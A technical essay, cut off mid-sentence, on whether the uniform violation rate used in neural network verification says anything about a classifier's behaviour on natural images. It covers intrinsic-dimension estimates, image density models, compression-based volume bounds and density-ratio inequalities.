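# Does the volume of violating inputs tell us how a neural network behaves on natural images?

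## What is a violation rate, and what is the objection to it?

A violation rate is the fraction of a neural network's possible inputs, by volume, on which the network breaks a stated requirement. The idea belongs to neural network verification, where researchers try to prove what a trained network will do on whole sets of inputs, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Critics object that for networks that classify images, a violation rate of 3% does not mean three failures in every hundred uses. Nearly all of the input volume consists of images that look like television static, which no camera produces in normal use.

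### From one bad input to a fraction

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, and after rescaling each number lies between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, D. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the standard notation p(c | x) for the probability that the network assigns to class c for an image x in [0,1]^D. The set [0,1]^D is an input box, which is a set of inputs in which each coordinate lies between a lower and an upper limit.

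A box can also be narrower. Suppose a network sorts images into "red light", "green light" and "no light". An engineer might require that it never answer "green light" for images in which a particular 8 by 8 patch is bright red. These images form a box in which 192 coordinates have narrow limits and the other 2,880 may take any value from 0 to 1. A requirement on the outputs for all inputs in a given set is called a property.

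A traditional verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or returns a counterexample, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. Researchers have mostly applied such verifiers to local robustness, the requirement that the network give the same class to every input within a small distance ε of one chosen image.

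Knowing whether a network has a counterexample doesn't tell us how many it has. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes mistakes, so a verifier that could handle a network of that size would almost certainly find a counterexample. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell, and for that it matters whether the counterexample has a trillion other counterexamples near it or none.

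Testing can miss violating inputs. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to cross a small grid without hitting obstacles. They ran 25 of the agents for 500 episodes each, roughly 120,000 actions per agent, and none collided. A formal search of the same agents' input space still found regions where they would move straight into an obstacle.

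### Counting the violations

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, made the quantity itself the object of study. (DNN stands for deep neural network, and the # sign is the usual mark for the counting version of a problem.) An instance of their problem has three parts: a trained network N, a condition P that picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition Q on the output. Q describes the unwanted behavior, so an input that meets P and leads to an output that meets Q is a violation. The set of all violations is

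Γ = { x : P(x) and Q(N(x)) }.

Ordinary verification asks whether Γ has any members. The counting problem asks how many, and the violation rate divides that number by the number of inputs that meet P:

violation rate = |Γ| / |{ x : P(x) }|.

The running example in Marzari and colleagues' paper is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one output, which should never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so a yes-or-no verifier could stop there. To measure how widely the network fails, Marzari and colleagues divided each axis into steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

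The exact method of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violating point and whether it contains a satisfying one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. In the end every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and the sizes of the unsafe pieces add up to the rate. Exact counting is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions. In their experiments, the exact counter needed more than three hours for networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours for networks with five.

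A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, so in practice people estimate the violation rate. The simplest way is to draw points at random from the box and record what share of them violate the property. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, describe their target as a volume, which they estimate by sampling the input domain. In the experiments of *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023), however, faster approximate methods could miss very small violation rates.

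As the grid's steps shrink, the share of grid points that are violations approaches the share of the box's volume that violations fill. For continuous inputs, the "number" of violations means this share of volume. Measuring by volume, like counting grid points, gives equal weight to equal volumes, which mathematicians call the uniform measure.

### Is the rate a probability?

Marzari and colleagues propose using the count to rank networks or guide training. They also propose storing the violating regions and blocking the network's action whenever an input falls inside them, which works wherever the inputs come from. The dispute is over their claim that the ratio "provides an estimate of the probability of committing an unsafe action". They explain that if we draw ten inputs uniformly from the box in the running example, about eight will break the property.

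For uniform draws this is correct, and the proof takes a line. Let B be the box, V its violating part, and p the probability density of the inputs. Webb and colleagues write the probability of a violation as an integral, which in this notation is

Pr(violation) = ∫_V p(x) dx.

If the inputs are uniform, p(x) equals 1/vol(B) everywhere in the box, and the integral equals vol(V)/vol(B), the violation rate. For another p, the integral will usually have a different value. Webb and colleagues therefore treat p as a separate input model that the user must supply. Later work on probabilistic verification also takes the distribution as given. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute guaranteed ranges for the probability of safe behavior under a given input distribution. *ProCerDCL* (2026), on a method for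 checking that compiler optimization preserves a network's behavior, warns that the chosen distribution "need not represent deployment traffic".

Depending on p, a network can fail never or always with the same violation rate. In the two-input example, 1,250 grid points are safe and the other 8,951 are not, so the violation rate is 87.7%. A machine running this network would never fail if its sensors delivered only readings from the safe points, and would fail every time if they delivered only readings from the others.

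Inputs are uniform when an engineer deliberately feeds the network random points on a test bench. They are roughly uniform when the box describes only the error of a sensor and that error spreads evenly over a known interval. Other examples are hard to find. A robot's next state follows from its last one and the laws of motion, and the pixels of a photograph depend on what stood in front of the lens. The data distribution, meaning the probability with which inputs occur in the setting where the network is used, has to be learned from that setting because the limits of the box do not determine it.

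Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, who introduced the violation rate, wrote in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) that it does not measure the true probability of a violation in typical use, because the states in the box are not equally likely. A year later, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they went further and called the rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence came from 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, in which the agent rarely visited the violating states.

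*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) used the same phrase for a simulated surgical robot that pulls fat tissue aside to expose a tumor. The robot's control network had an average violation rate of 3.07% over eleven properties, and it rarely entered a violating state in 1,000 episodes. This result and the earlier one are good evidence that the rate overstated the danger for those two systems. But the rate is not an upper bound on how often a system fails in general. The second imaginary machine above has a violation rate of 87.7% and fails 100% of the time.

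Pore and colleagues also plotted two of the robot's inputs against each other, the instrument's position along one axis and its distance from the target. In normal operation the states lay close to a straight line. Most of the violations were far from that line, at low positions and large distances. A violation rate computed over the whole square would include these violations, even though the robot rarely reaches that region in normal operation.

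### The data manifold

With images, the square becomes a box with thousands of dimensions, and the line becomes what researchers call the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs are supposed to lie. A natural image here is one that a camera would produce in use. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) describes pixel space as almost entirely full of images that look like noise, with the natural ones forming a much lower-dimensional set inside it. That set is curved. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs lies exactly halfway between them, but it looks like a double exposure and is not a natural image.

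Photographs of a mug on a table illustrate what "low-dimensional" means. Turning the mug a little or dimming the lamp produces a slightly different point in pixel space that is still a natural image. If the scene has five such adjustments, its photographs form a set with five independent directions of movement, so its intrinsic dimension, d, is 5. The remaining 3,072 − 5 = 3,067 directions lead off the set, and their number is its codimension. Similarly, according to *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020), a natural image has many natural images close by, but most directions away from it lead toward noise.

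The photograph of the turned mug is an on-manifold input, while an image whose 3,072 values come from a random number generator is off-manifold. The mug photograph with a faint grain added to every pixel is also, strictly, off-manifold, even though anybody would still call it a mug. Recognizable images are those that people can label, whether or not a camera would produce them, and they far outnumber natural images.

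An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. For example, someone might make each pixel of the mug photograph a shade lighter or darker, a change too small to see, and the network would then label it "dog". Webb and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image x′ + δ, where x′ is the original, δ is a change of size less than ε, and the predicted class differs from the one for x′. Such inputs are very close to natural images, but random sampling seldom finds them. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) gives a reason to think that they fill very little volume, which is that if they were common, a few tries with random noise would be enough to hit one. An image can therefore have an adversarial example next to it while the violation rate in a small box around it is practically zero.

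### The objection

The objection is that the violation rate describes how the network behaves on noise. A point drawn uniformly from the traffic-light box is a red square in a field of colored static. If the network answers "green light" on 40% of such images, it doesn't follow that a car using it would run four red lights in ten, because the car would never encounter a red square in static on the street. The box also contains the real photographs of red lights, but they take up so little of its volume that the network could get all of them right or all of them wrong without visibly changing the 40%.

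Verification researchers have themselves made a broader version of this objection. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that specifications should cover only on-manifold inputs, because a network should never receive off-manifold inputs in normal operation and there is no reason to require any particular behavior from it if it does. They add that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the data manifold. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training images.

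Their target is specifications in general, including those for yes-or-no verification. A fraction is more exposed to the point than a proof is. A proof that no input in the box breaks the property covers the natural images along with everything else, whereas a fraction is an average, and the static outweighs the photographs in it. (The complaint has less force for low-dimensional controllers, such as the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft on which researchers often test these methods, where a uniform rate is easier to interpret.)

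The objection combines three claims, and a person could accept one and reject the next. The first is that natural images take up a negligible part of the box. This is a question of geometry and measurement, and the answer may depend on whether we count only images a camera would produce or every image people can recognize.

The next step in the objection is to infer from the small volume of natural images that we can learn nothing about them from the violation rate. This doesn't follow. If natural images are a negligible part of the box, they contribute almost nothing to the rate. But a network uses the same weights on static and on photographs, so it is conceivable that networks which do badly on one tend to do badly on the other. We would need experiments to find out whether they do.

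The last claim is a value judgment that behavior on unnatural inputs, which the rate does measure, is unimportant. It depends heavily on the words "normal operation", but a camera can break, and an attacker can send inputs other than photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues themselves list a class of properties, including global robustness, that require guarantees for any input, near the data manifold or far from it.

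## How small a part of pixel space do natural images fill?

The claim that natural images fill a negligible part of the input box usually rests on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. If natural 32 × 32 color images lay exactly on a 20-dimensional surface inside their 3,072-dimensional box, their volume would be zero, just as a sheet with no thickness has no volume. There are good reasons to doubt that images fit this description exactly, but we can derive the claim about volume from how well images compress, without assuming a manifold.

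### Two informal arguments

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two arguments from the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) for the hypothesis. One is that small transformations, such as changing the brightness or contrast, connect natural images to each other. The other is that random pixels almost never form a picture, so natural images must be concentrated in a very small part of the space.

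Neither argument establishes the hypothesis. Being able to change a photograph in a handful of directions and still have a photograph puts a lower limit on the intrinsic dimension, but not an upper one, since there may be thousands of other directions that nobody has listed. A set can also be too small to hit by choosing pixels at random without being low-dimensional. For example, the images in which every value lies between 0.25 and 0.75 form a smaller box that has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only 2^−3,072 of the original box, or about 10^−925.

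### Estimating the dimension from distances

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension d from the distances between neighboring data points. The two-nearest-neighbors estimator needs only two distances per image. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes and compares eight methods, including this one.

For an image x in the dataset, T₁ and T₂ are the straight-line distances in pixel space to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. If the data around x lie evenly on a flat, d-dimensional patch, then for a given T₂ the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere inside the d-dimensional ball of radius T₂ around x. The volume of that ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the nearest neighbor lies within a fraction s of the distance T₂ with probability s^d. For example, the nearest neighbor is less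 than half as far away as the second in half of all cases on a line (d = 1), a quarter of cases on a plane, and about one case in a million in 20 dimensions. So the more dimensions the data have, the closer the two distances tend to be.

It follows that the natural logarithm of T₂/T₁ has an average of 1/d. We can therefore compute this logarithm for every image in the dataset, take the average and invert it. If the second neighbor is typically about 5% farther away than the nearest, the average is about 0.05 and the estimated dimension is 20. (The published method fits a line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging them, but it relies on the same relation.)

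Pope and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood estimator, which extends the idea to the k nearest neighbors of each of n images:

estimate of d = [ (1 / (n(k − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log( T_k(xᵢ) / T_j(xᵢ) ) ]^−1,

where i runs over the images and j from 1 to k − 1. With a larger k the estimate is steadier, but it draws on neighbors farther from x, where the patch may no longer be flat or the data even.

They applied it to seven standard datasets, with k between 3 and 20. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the estimated dimension was between 26 and 43, although each image had 150,528 values at the size they used. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, which consists of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes, and 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Later papers cite these figures as the empirical confirmation of the manifold hypothesis.

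### Checking the estimates against known dimensions

Other results in the same paper should make us cautious about the figures. Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images from a generative model, which turns a short vector of numbers into an image. If all but ten of those numbers are fixed at zero, the set of images it can produce has at most ten dimensions. They also added random noise with a known number of dimensions to CIFAR-10, so that the dataset had at least that many. The table compares some of their results with two from Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, all from maximum-likelihood estimators.

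| Data | Actual dimension | Estimate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated dog pictures, 10 free numbers | at most 10 | about 10 | Pope and colleagues |
| Generated dog pictures, 128 free numbers | at most 128 | 20 to 32 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 with 256-dimensional noise | at least 256 | 20 to 28 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 with 2,560-dimensional noise | at least 2,560 | 136 to 197 | Pope and colleagues |
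| 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere | 20 | 13.5 | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |
| Pictures of one sculpted face, with camera and light varying | 3 | 4.3 | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |

The estimator works well when the dimension is small but gives estimates that are far too low when it is large. In many dimensions even the nearest neighbors are far away, and a ball big enough to reach them includes curved and uneven parts of the data. In the third row, a dataset known to have at least 256 dimensions gets an estimate of 20 to 28, not much above the 13 to 21 for the unaltered photographs with the same range of k. So an estimate of 26 for ImageNet doesn't rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

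Noise in the data has the opposite effect. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's experiments, it raised the estimates from all eight estimators, and larger samples did not correct this. They find it difficult to choose a neighborhood size because noise hides the structure of a small neighborhood, while a large one is no longer flat.

The estimates also vary by method. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 dimensions from maximum likelihood with k = 5, but three other methods gave them 7, 11 and 96. For MNIST's images of the digit 1, the survey's estimates run from 7.9 to 84.7, and the highest came from a method that had been among the best on artificial data. That method counts directions in which neighboring points vary noticeably, and the count can be large for real images because they vary a little in a great many directions.

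I wouldn't throw the numbers out entirely, since they do rank datasets sensibly.

 

The ranking of the seven datasets by estimated dimension barely changed with k. In experiments on several of them, networks generally needed more training images for datasets with higher estimates. But the estimates of d could easily be too low by a factor of ten.

### One manifold, many, or none

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, doubted that this holds for images, since it presumably takes more numbers to describe a handwritten 8 than a handwritten 1. They ran the maximum-likelihood estimator separately on each class of six datasets and found a wide range of dimensions in all of them except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they repeated the estimates on random subsets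 of a class, the results varied much less than they did between classes, so chance doesn't explain the differences. (These are dimensions of the data, and not of the far larger sets of inputs to which a network gives each label.)

They concluded that image data lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. Their evidence that the manifolds are separate is indirect. A generative model that continuously transforms one connected latent space (the space of its input vectors) can only produce a connected set of images. So if the classes are disconnected, a separate model for each class should do better than one model for all of them. With the same amount of computing, the separate models produced better images on four of five datasets. But generating images of a single class is easier than generating images of every class, whether or not the classes are disconnected.

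The objection to violation rates applies equally whether natural images lie on one manifold or a thousand, because a thousand manifolds that each have zero volume in pixel space still have zero volume together.

What would matter is a region where the data aren't thin at all. To look for one, we need a dimension for each point. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, define the local intrinsic dimension of x as the dimension of the particular manifold that x belongs to. They prove, under mild conditions, that it equals the rate at which probability grows in small balls around x:

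local dimension at x = lim (as r → 0) of d log Pr(X is within r of x) / d log r.

Doubling a very small radius doubles the probability on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 2^20 on a 20-dimensional manifold.

For digital photographs, the strict limit is always zero, because each pixel value is one of 256 levels and a ball with a radius of less than one level contains only one image. A useful answer therefore has to include a scale, such as "the dimension at a distance of about ten gray levels per pixel".

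### Giving every image a probability

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate an image's log probability. They also measured dimension at many scales, but the estimates of each image's probability density are more directly useful here.

The obvious difficulty is that probabilities must add up to 1, and nobody can sum over all possible images. Guth and colleagues avoid the sum by training the network on slopes. They take a photograph x with D pixel values, add Gaussian noise of variance t to each value, and call the noisy result y. The network returns a number U(y, t), which should equal −log p(y) for images at that noise level. Its slopes should then satisfy two equations, in which E[… | y] is the average over all clean images that could have produced y:

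slope of U with respect to y = E[ (y − x)/t | y ],

slope of U with respect to t = E[ D/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y ].

The right side of the upper equation is the noise in y, divided by t. Learning this slope therefore amounts to learning to remove noise, which diffusion models already do well. These image generators start from static and clean it up step by step. But if two groups of images have nothing between them, we can't tell from the slopes within each group alone which group is more probable.

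The lower equation solves this problem by linking noise levels. With enough noise the two groups merge, so the network can compare them through the noisy images they share. At the highest noise level the data are practically Gaussian, so their log probability has a known formula, which fixes the one constant that the slopes don't determine.

To test the results, Guth and colleagues split the training photographs into two halves and trained a network on images from each. With 100,000 training images apiece, the two networks assigned nearly the same log probability to every image, so the values depend little on the choice of training photographs. Both networks could still share an error, and there is no proof that training brings U close to the truth.

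### What the probabilities show

The photographs in this analysis are grayscale, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels each. Log density is measured in decibels per pixel, so 10 decibels per pixel is a factor of 10 for each pixel, or 10^4,096 for the whole image. The uniform measure on the box has a density of 1 everywhere, which is 0 decibels.

The average over the 50,000 test images was 11.4 decibels per pixel. Guth and colleagues convert this to 4.20 bits per pixel, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image. They estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are natural, a share of 10^−4,680.

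The individual values were spread over 34.4 decibels per pixel, so the most probable image had about 10^14,000 times the density of the least probable. Photographs therefore don't show the concentration of measure found in many high-dimensional distributions. If the pixels were independent, for example, an image's log probability would be a sum of 4,096 separate terms whose variations would mostly cancel, so nearly all images would have a log probability close to the average.

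Images with a density 10^14,000 times lower still turn up in a sample of 50,000 because there are correspondingly more of them. For example, a picture full of fine texture has a much lower density than a picture of a small object on a blank background, but there are vastly more ways to make one.

The local dimension varies just as widely. Guth and colleagues define it through denoising:

effective dimension at x and t = (1/t) × E‖x − (best guess of x from y)‖².

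Suppose the images near x form a flat d-dimensional sheet. The denoiser can easily remove noise that pushes x off the sheet, but it cannot remove noise that moves x along the sheet, because the result is another plausible image. This leaves an error of t for each of the d directions along the sheet, so dividing the total error by t gives d.

For noise variances between 10^−9 and 10^−2, the dimensions of the images' surroundings covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. (A variance of 10^−2 means noise of about 25 gray levels per pixel.) High-probability images, such as blank ones, had low-dimensional surroundings even at fairly small scales, while highly textured images had nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large ones. Some of this range is uninformative, because the steps between gray levels interfere below a variance of about 10^−5 and the network's density forces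 the dimension to reach 4,096 as the noise goes to zero. But the difference between blank and textured images at larger scales is hard to reconcile with one low-dimensional manifold, or with one for each class.

This model is also in some tension with the claim that classes are disconnected. Lowering a photograph's contrast raises its density in the model, so any two photographs are connected by a path of high-density images that fades the first to plain gray and then fades in the second. This doesn't refute Brown and colleagues, because nearly blank images can have an enormous density even if hardly anyone photographs them. As Guth and colleagues point out, a class of images that makes up a fraction f of the data and fills a volume V has a density of f/V, and in thousands of dimensions the differences in V far outweigh those in f.

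Averaging two photographs of medium or high probability sharply lowers the density, as we would expect of a double exposure. But averaging two images full of texture raises it slightly, since the result is another texture with less contrast.

### The volume near a manifold

Suppose for the moment that the manifold hypothesis is right. A manifold M has no volume, so to be fair to the violation rate we should count the images close to it too. Let the tube around M be all points within a distance r of it. A curve in ordinary space thickens into a hose, whose volume is its length times the area of its cross-section. In general the cross-section is a ball in the D − d directions that leave the manifold:

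Vol(tube) ≈ Vol_d(M) × π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) × r^n, with n = D − d.

Here Vol_d(M) is the d-dimensional volume of M (a length for d = 1, an area for d = 2), and Γ(n/2 + 1) equals the factorial of n/2 when n is even. The approximation requires r to be small compared with ρ, the radius of M's tightest bend, and different parts of M to be more than 2r apart so that the tube doesn't overlap itself. An upper limit needs weaker conditions, because overlaps only reduce the volume and, on a smooth manifold without edges, bending can increase it by a factor of at most (1 + r/ρ)^d. With d = 20 and r = ρ, this factor is about a million.

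A distance of r = 1, spread evenly over D = 3,072 values, changes each value by 1/√3,072 = 0.018, or about 4.6 of the 255 gray levels, which looks like faint grain. With d = 20, the factor that multiplies Vol_d(M) is π^1,526 / 1,526!, or about 10^−3,439. Multiplying or dividing this by a million would change the exponent by only 6. The disagreement among estimators of d also matters little, since the factor is still about 10^−3,331 with d = 100.

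The estimate is weak because nobody knows Vol_d(M). A flat 20-dimensional slice through the box has a volume of less than 10^28, so M would need more than 10^3,410 times the volume of such a slice before its tube could fill the box. That seems very unlikely for a 20-dimensional set of photographs, but the formula doesn't exclude it. And if the set of natural images is nearly full-dimensional around images full of texture, the formula doesn't apply there.

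### Counting without a manifold

A different calculation avoids these problems. If a model assigns a probability to every possible 8-bit image, and the probabilities add up to 1, then at most 2^t images can have a probability of 2^−t or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. An ideal compression program based on the model would store each of these images in t bits or fewer, so the bound amounts to a limit on the number of short files.

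For 64 × 64 color images, which have 12,288 values, Guth and colleagues report an average of 3.36 bits per value. This gives

t = 3.36 × 12,288 ≈ 41,288 bits,

while the number of possible images is 2^(8 × 12,288) = 2^98,304. The images to which the model gives at least this probability therefore make up at most

2^(41,288 − 98,304) = 2^−57,016 ≈ 10^−17,164

of all images. It doesn't matter whether they lie on one manifold, on many or on none.

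The model's probabilities add up to 1 only approximately, and 3.36 bits is an average that many natural images exceed. PixelCNN, an older model in the comparison by Guth and colleagues, has probabilities that add up to exactly 1. Its average is 3.57 bits per value, and the same calculation then gives 10^−16,387. Since no image can take fewer than zero bits, at least half of natural images, weighted by how often they occur, must take less than twice this average, or 7.14 bits per value. Even by this very pessimistic count, the images that take fewer than 7.14 bits per value make up at most 10^−3,181 of all possible images.

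The least probable of Guth and colleagues' example photographs, and so the hardest to compress, had a density of about 2.5 decibels per pixel, or 10^1,024 times the uniform density. By the same reasoning, the points with at least that density fill at most 10^−1,024 of the box, provided that the model's total probability is close to 1. This region can still be full-dimensional around the images, just as a grain of sand is three-dimensional but fills very little of a stadium.

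### Recognizable images

Photographs with added noise are also recognizable images, and the counting argument still works when the noise is faint. If we surround each of the 2^41,288 images above with a ball of radius 2, which in this larger box again means about 4.6 gray levels per value, each ball has a volume of about 10^−13,857. Together the balls fill at most 10^−1,428 of the box. At about 6 gray levels, this upper bound reaches 1 and no longer tells us anything, because the balls around similar photographs overlap and adding their volumes counts the same images many times.

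If we accept a 20-dimensional manifold, the tube formula lets us include images farther from it. With r = 10, or 46 gray levels per value, the factor for 32 × 32 images is still about 10^−387. Many photographs remain recognizable with that much noise. However, this result again depends on the manifold, and on its unknown volume.

The informal argument about random pixels may be the best evidence for recognizable images of every kind, including drawings and heavily damaged photographs. Someone who looked at a million random images and recognized none could be 95% confident that recognizable images fill less than about three millionths of the box. This limit is far weaker than 10^−17,164, but it is small enough to ignore when the violation rate is 3%.

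## Can a uniform violation rate say anything about natural inputs?

Natural images contribute practically nothing to a violation rate, but the rate could still be indirect evidence about how the network behaves on them if that behavior is related to its behavior in most of the box. Probability theory gives a relationship that holds for every network, but it is far too weak to be useful for images.

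### The density-ratio bound

Let U be the uniform measure, P the data distribution and V the violating part of the box. Then U(V) is the violation rate, and P(V) is how often the network fails in use. The density ratio ρ(x) compares the two distributions at a point x. It is 3 where natural inputs are three times as dense as uniform ones, and 0 where natural inputs never occur. If M is the largest value of ρ in the box, then

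P(V) = ∫_V ρ(x) dU(x) ≤ M × U(V).

With M = 3 and a violation rate of 2%, for example, the network fails on at most 6% of natural inputs. According to a general result in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), M is also the upper limit of P(A)/U(A) over all sets A, so no smaller factor would be safe for every violating set. Applying the same inequality to the safe inputs gives a lower limit,

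P(V) ≥ 1 − M × (1 − U(V)),

which with M = 3 tells us something only if the violation rate is above two thirds.

For images, M is enormous. In the analysis by Guth and colleagues, a typical 64 × 64 grayscale photograph had about 10^4,670 times the uniform density, and M is at least that large. If a trillion random images produced no violations, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate on random images is below 3 × 10^−12. But the resulting bound on the failure rate for photographs would be about 10^4,658, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. Webb and colleagues' splitting method can estimate much smaller rates by breaking a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. But if each stage kept a tenth of the samples, the method would need more than 4,670 stages to give a useful bound, and the true violation rate on random images would have to be below about 10^−4,670.

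M is a worst case over the whole box, so we might hope to do better with an average. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), a theoretical paper on learning from one distribution and predicting on another, relaxes the limit on the largest ratio to a limit on the average of ρ² under the first distribution. Here that leads to

P(V) ≤ √( average of ρ² under U × U(V) ).

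The average of ρ² under U equals the average of ρ over natural images, which is again at least about 10^4,670. This bound is therefore also uninformative until the violation rate falls below 10^−4,670. If natural images lay exactly on a manifold, both bounds would be uninformative at every rate above zero, because P would give probability 1 to a set with no volume. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) treats the divergence between two distributions as infinite in such cases.

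### Two classifiers with misleading rates

A better inequality wouldn't help, because we can describe classifiers whose violation rates are as misleading as possible. We can use the traffic-light box again, where an 8 by 8 patch is bright red, the other 2,880 values are free, and the network must never answer "green light".

We first need a small set S that contains the natural images. Suppose we round the free values to 256 levels, so that they take up 2,880 × 8 = 23,040 bits, and compress them losslessly. Let S be the images whose compressed file is more than 100 bits shorter than the original. Fewer than 2^22,940 files are that short, so S makes up less than 2^−100 of the box, or about 10^−30. Almost every photograph shrinks by more than 100 bits, which is only 13 bytes, and so belongs to S.

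Classifier A outputs "red light" on every image in S. Outside S, it outputs "green light" if a particular free value is below 0.99, and "red light" otherwise. Its violation rate is 99%, but it never fails on a natural image.

Classifier B labels every image in S "green light" and every other image "red light". Its violation rate is less than 10^−30, but it fails on every natural image in the box.

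A large enough neural network could carry out either procedure, since each is a fixed calculation on 8-bit numbers. Nobody would build one on purpose, but ordinary training could produce something similar. Training only on photographs doesn't specify how a network should classify static, so the network might classify every red light correctly but classify static as "green light". If someone accidentally swapped the "red light" and "green light" labels in the training set, the network would classify real red lights as green, yet its violation rate would be close to zero if it happened to classify static as "no light".

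We need an additional premise about the network or the data to infer anything about natural inputs from the uniform violation rate. A related difficulty arises in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*.

This theoretical paper (2025) studies how to check what function a network computes. It first counts errors under the uniform distribution, then notes that this may be too restrictive for neural networks and considers an arbitrary distribution of inputs.

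### Smoothness

One possible premise is that the network's output changes slowly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a simple result of this kind in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that at x the correct class leads every other class by at least 2, and that no score changes by more than 1 when the input moves up to r away from x. Within that distance the correct class can lose at most 1 and a rival can gain at most 1, so no rival can overtake it, and the network's correct answer at x extends to every input within r of x.

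The argument also works in the other direction. If the conditions hold at a randomly drawn point z, every photograph within r of z gets the same label as z. In a box around a photograph, one such point would be enough, so we wouldn't need a violation rate.

Over the whole pixel range, however, the premise cannot be true of any useful classifier. The squared distance from a photograph x to a uniformly random image is, on average,

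Σᵢ [ 1/12 + (xᵢ − 1/2)² ].

For 3,072 values, this gives a distance of 16 if the photograph is plain mid-gray and 32 if every value is 0 or 1. The distances for individual random images are close to the average. The distance depends on the photograph's contrast and brightness but not on what it shows. If r were large enough for a label to extend from static to a photograph of a red light, the same label would also extend to photographs of green lights with similar contrast.

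The premise can hold at short distances, but ordinary networks don't satisfy it. An adversarial example close to a correctly classified photograph proves that the network lacks either the smoothness or the lead there. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods that produced the smoothest networks near the data also produced the most robust ones, though these networks did much better on training images than on new ones.

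### Boxes with a few inputs

The other possible premise is that the natural inputs are spread over the box. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) proves a two-sided version of the density-ratio bound. If ρ lies between c and M everywhere, then the average error under P lies between c and M times the average error under U, and this holds for every model only if the ratios obey the same limits. For violations it means that

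c × U(V) ≤ P(V) ≤ M × U(V).

This can be useful for controllers with a few inputs. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still included it among its benchmarks. Each network has five inputs, which describe the relative position and the speeds of two aircraft. One property covers encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and forbids the network to give "clear of conflict" its highest score. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, and that one of these has a violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. If the density of real encounters in the region this property covers were everywhere between a third and three times the uniform density, that network would fail in between 0.8% and 16%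 of them.

That is a wide range, but an engineer could conclude from it that the problem is real. The limits of 3 and one third are made up, though, and someone would have to justify them with flight data.

Having few inputs doesn't guarantee a useful bound, because density ratios multiply from one input to the next. If real encounters were spread evenly and independently over half the range of each of the five inputs, M would be 2^5 = 32, and the bound for this network would exceed 100%. With 3,072 inputs, the same assumption gives M = 2^3,072. Pore and colleagues' surgical robot also had few inputs, but its states lay near a line.

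Even when the bound is loose, the rate may happen to be close to the truth. The exact difference is

P(V) − U(V) = covariance, under U, between ρ and violation,

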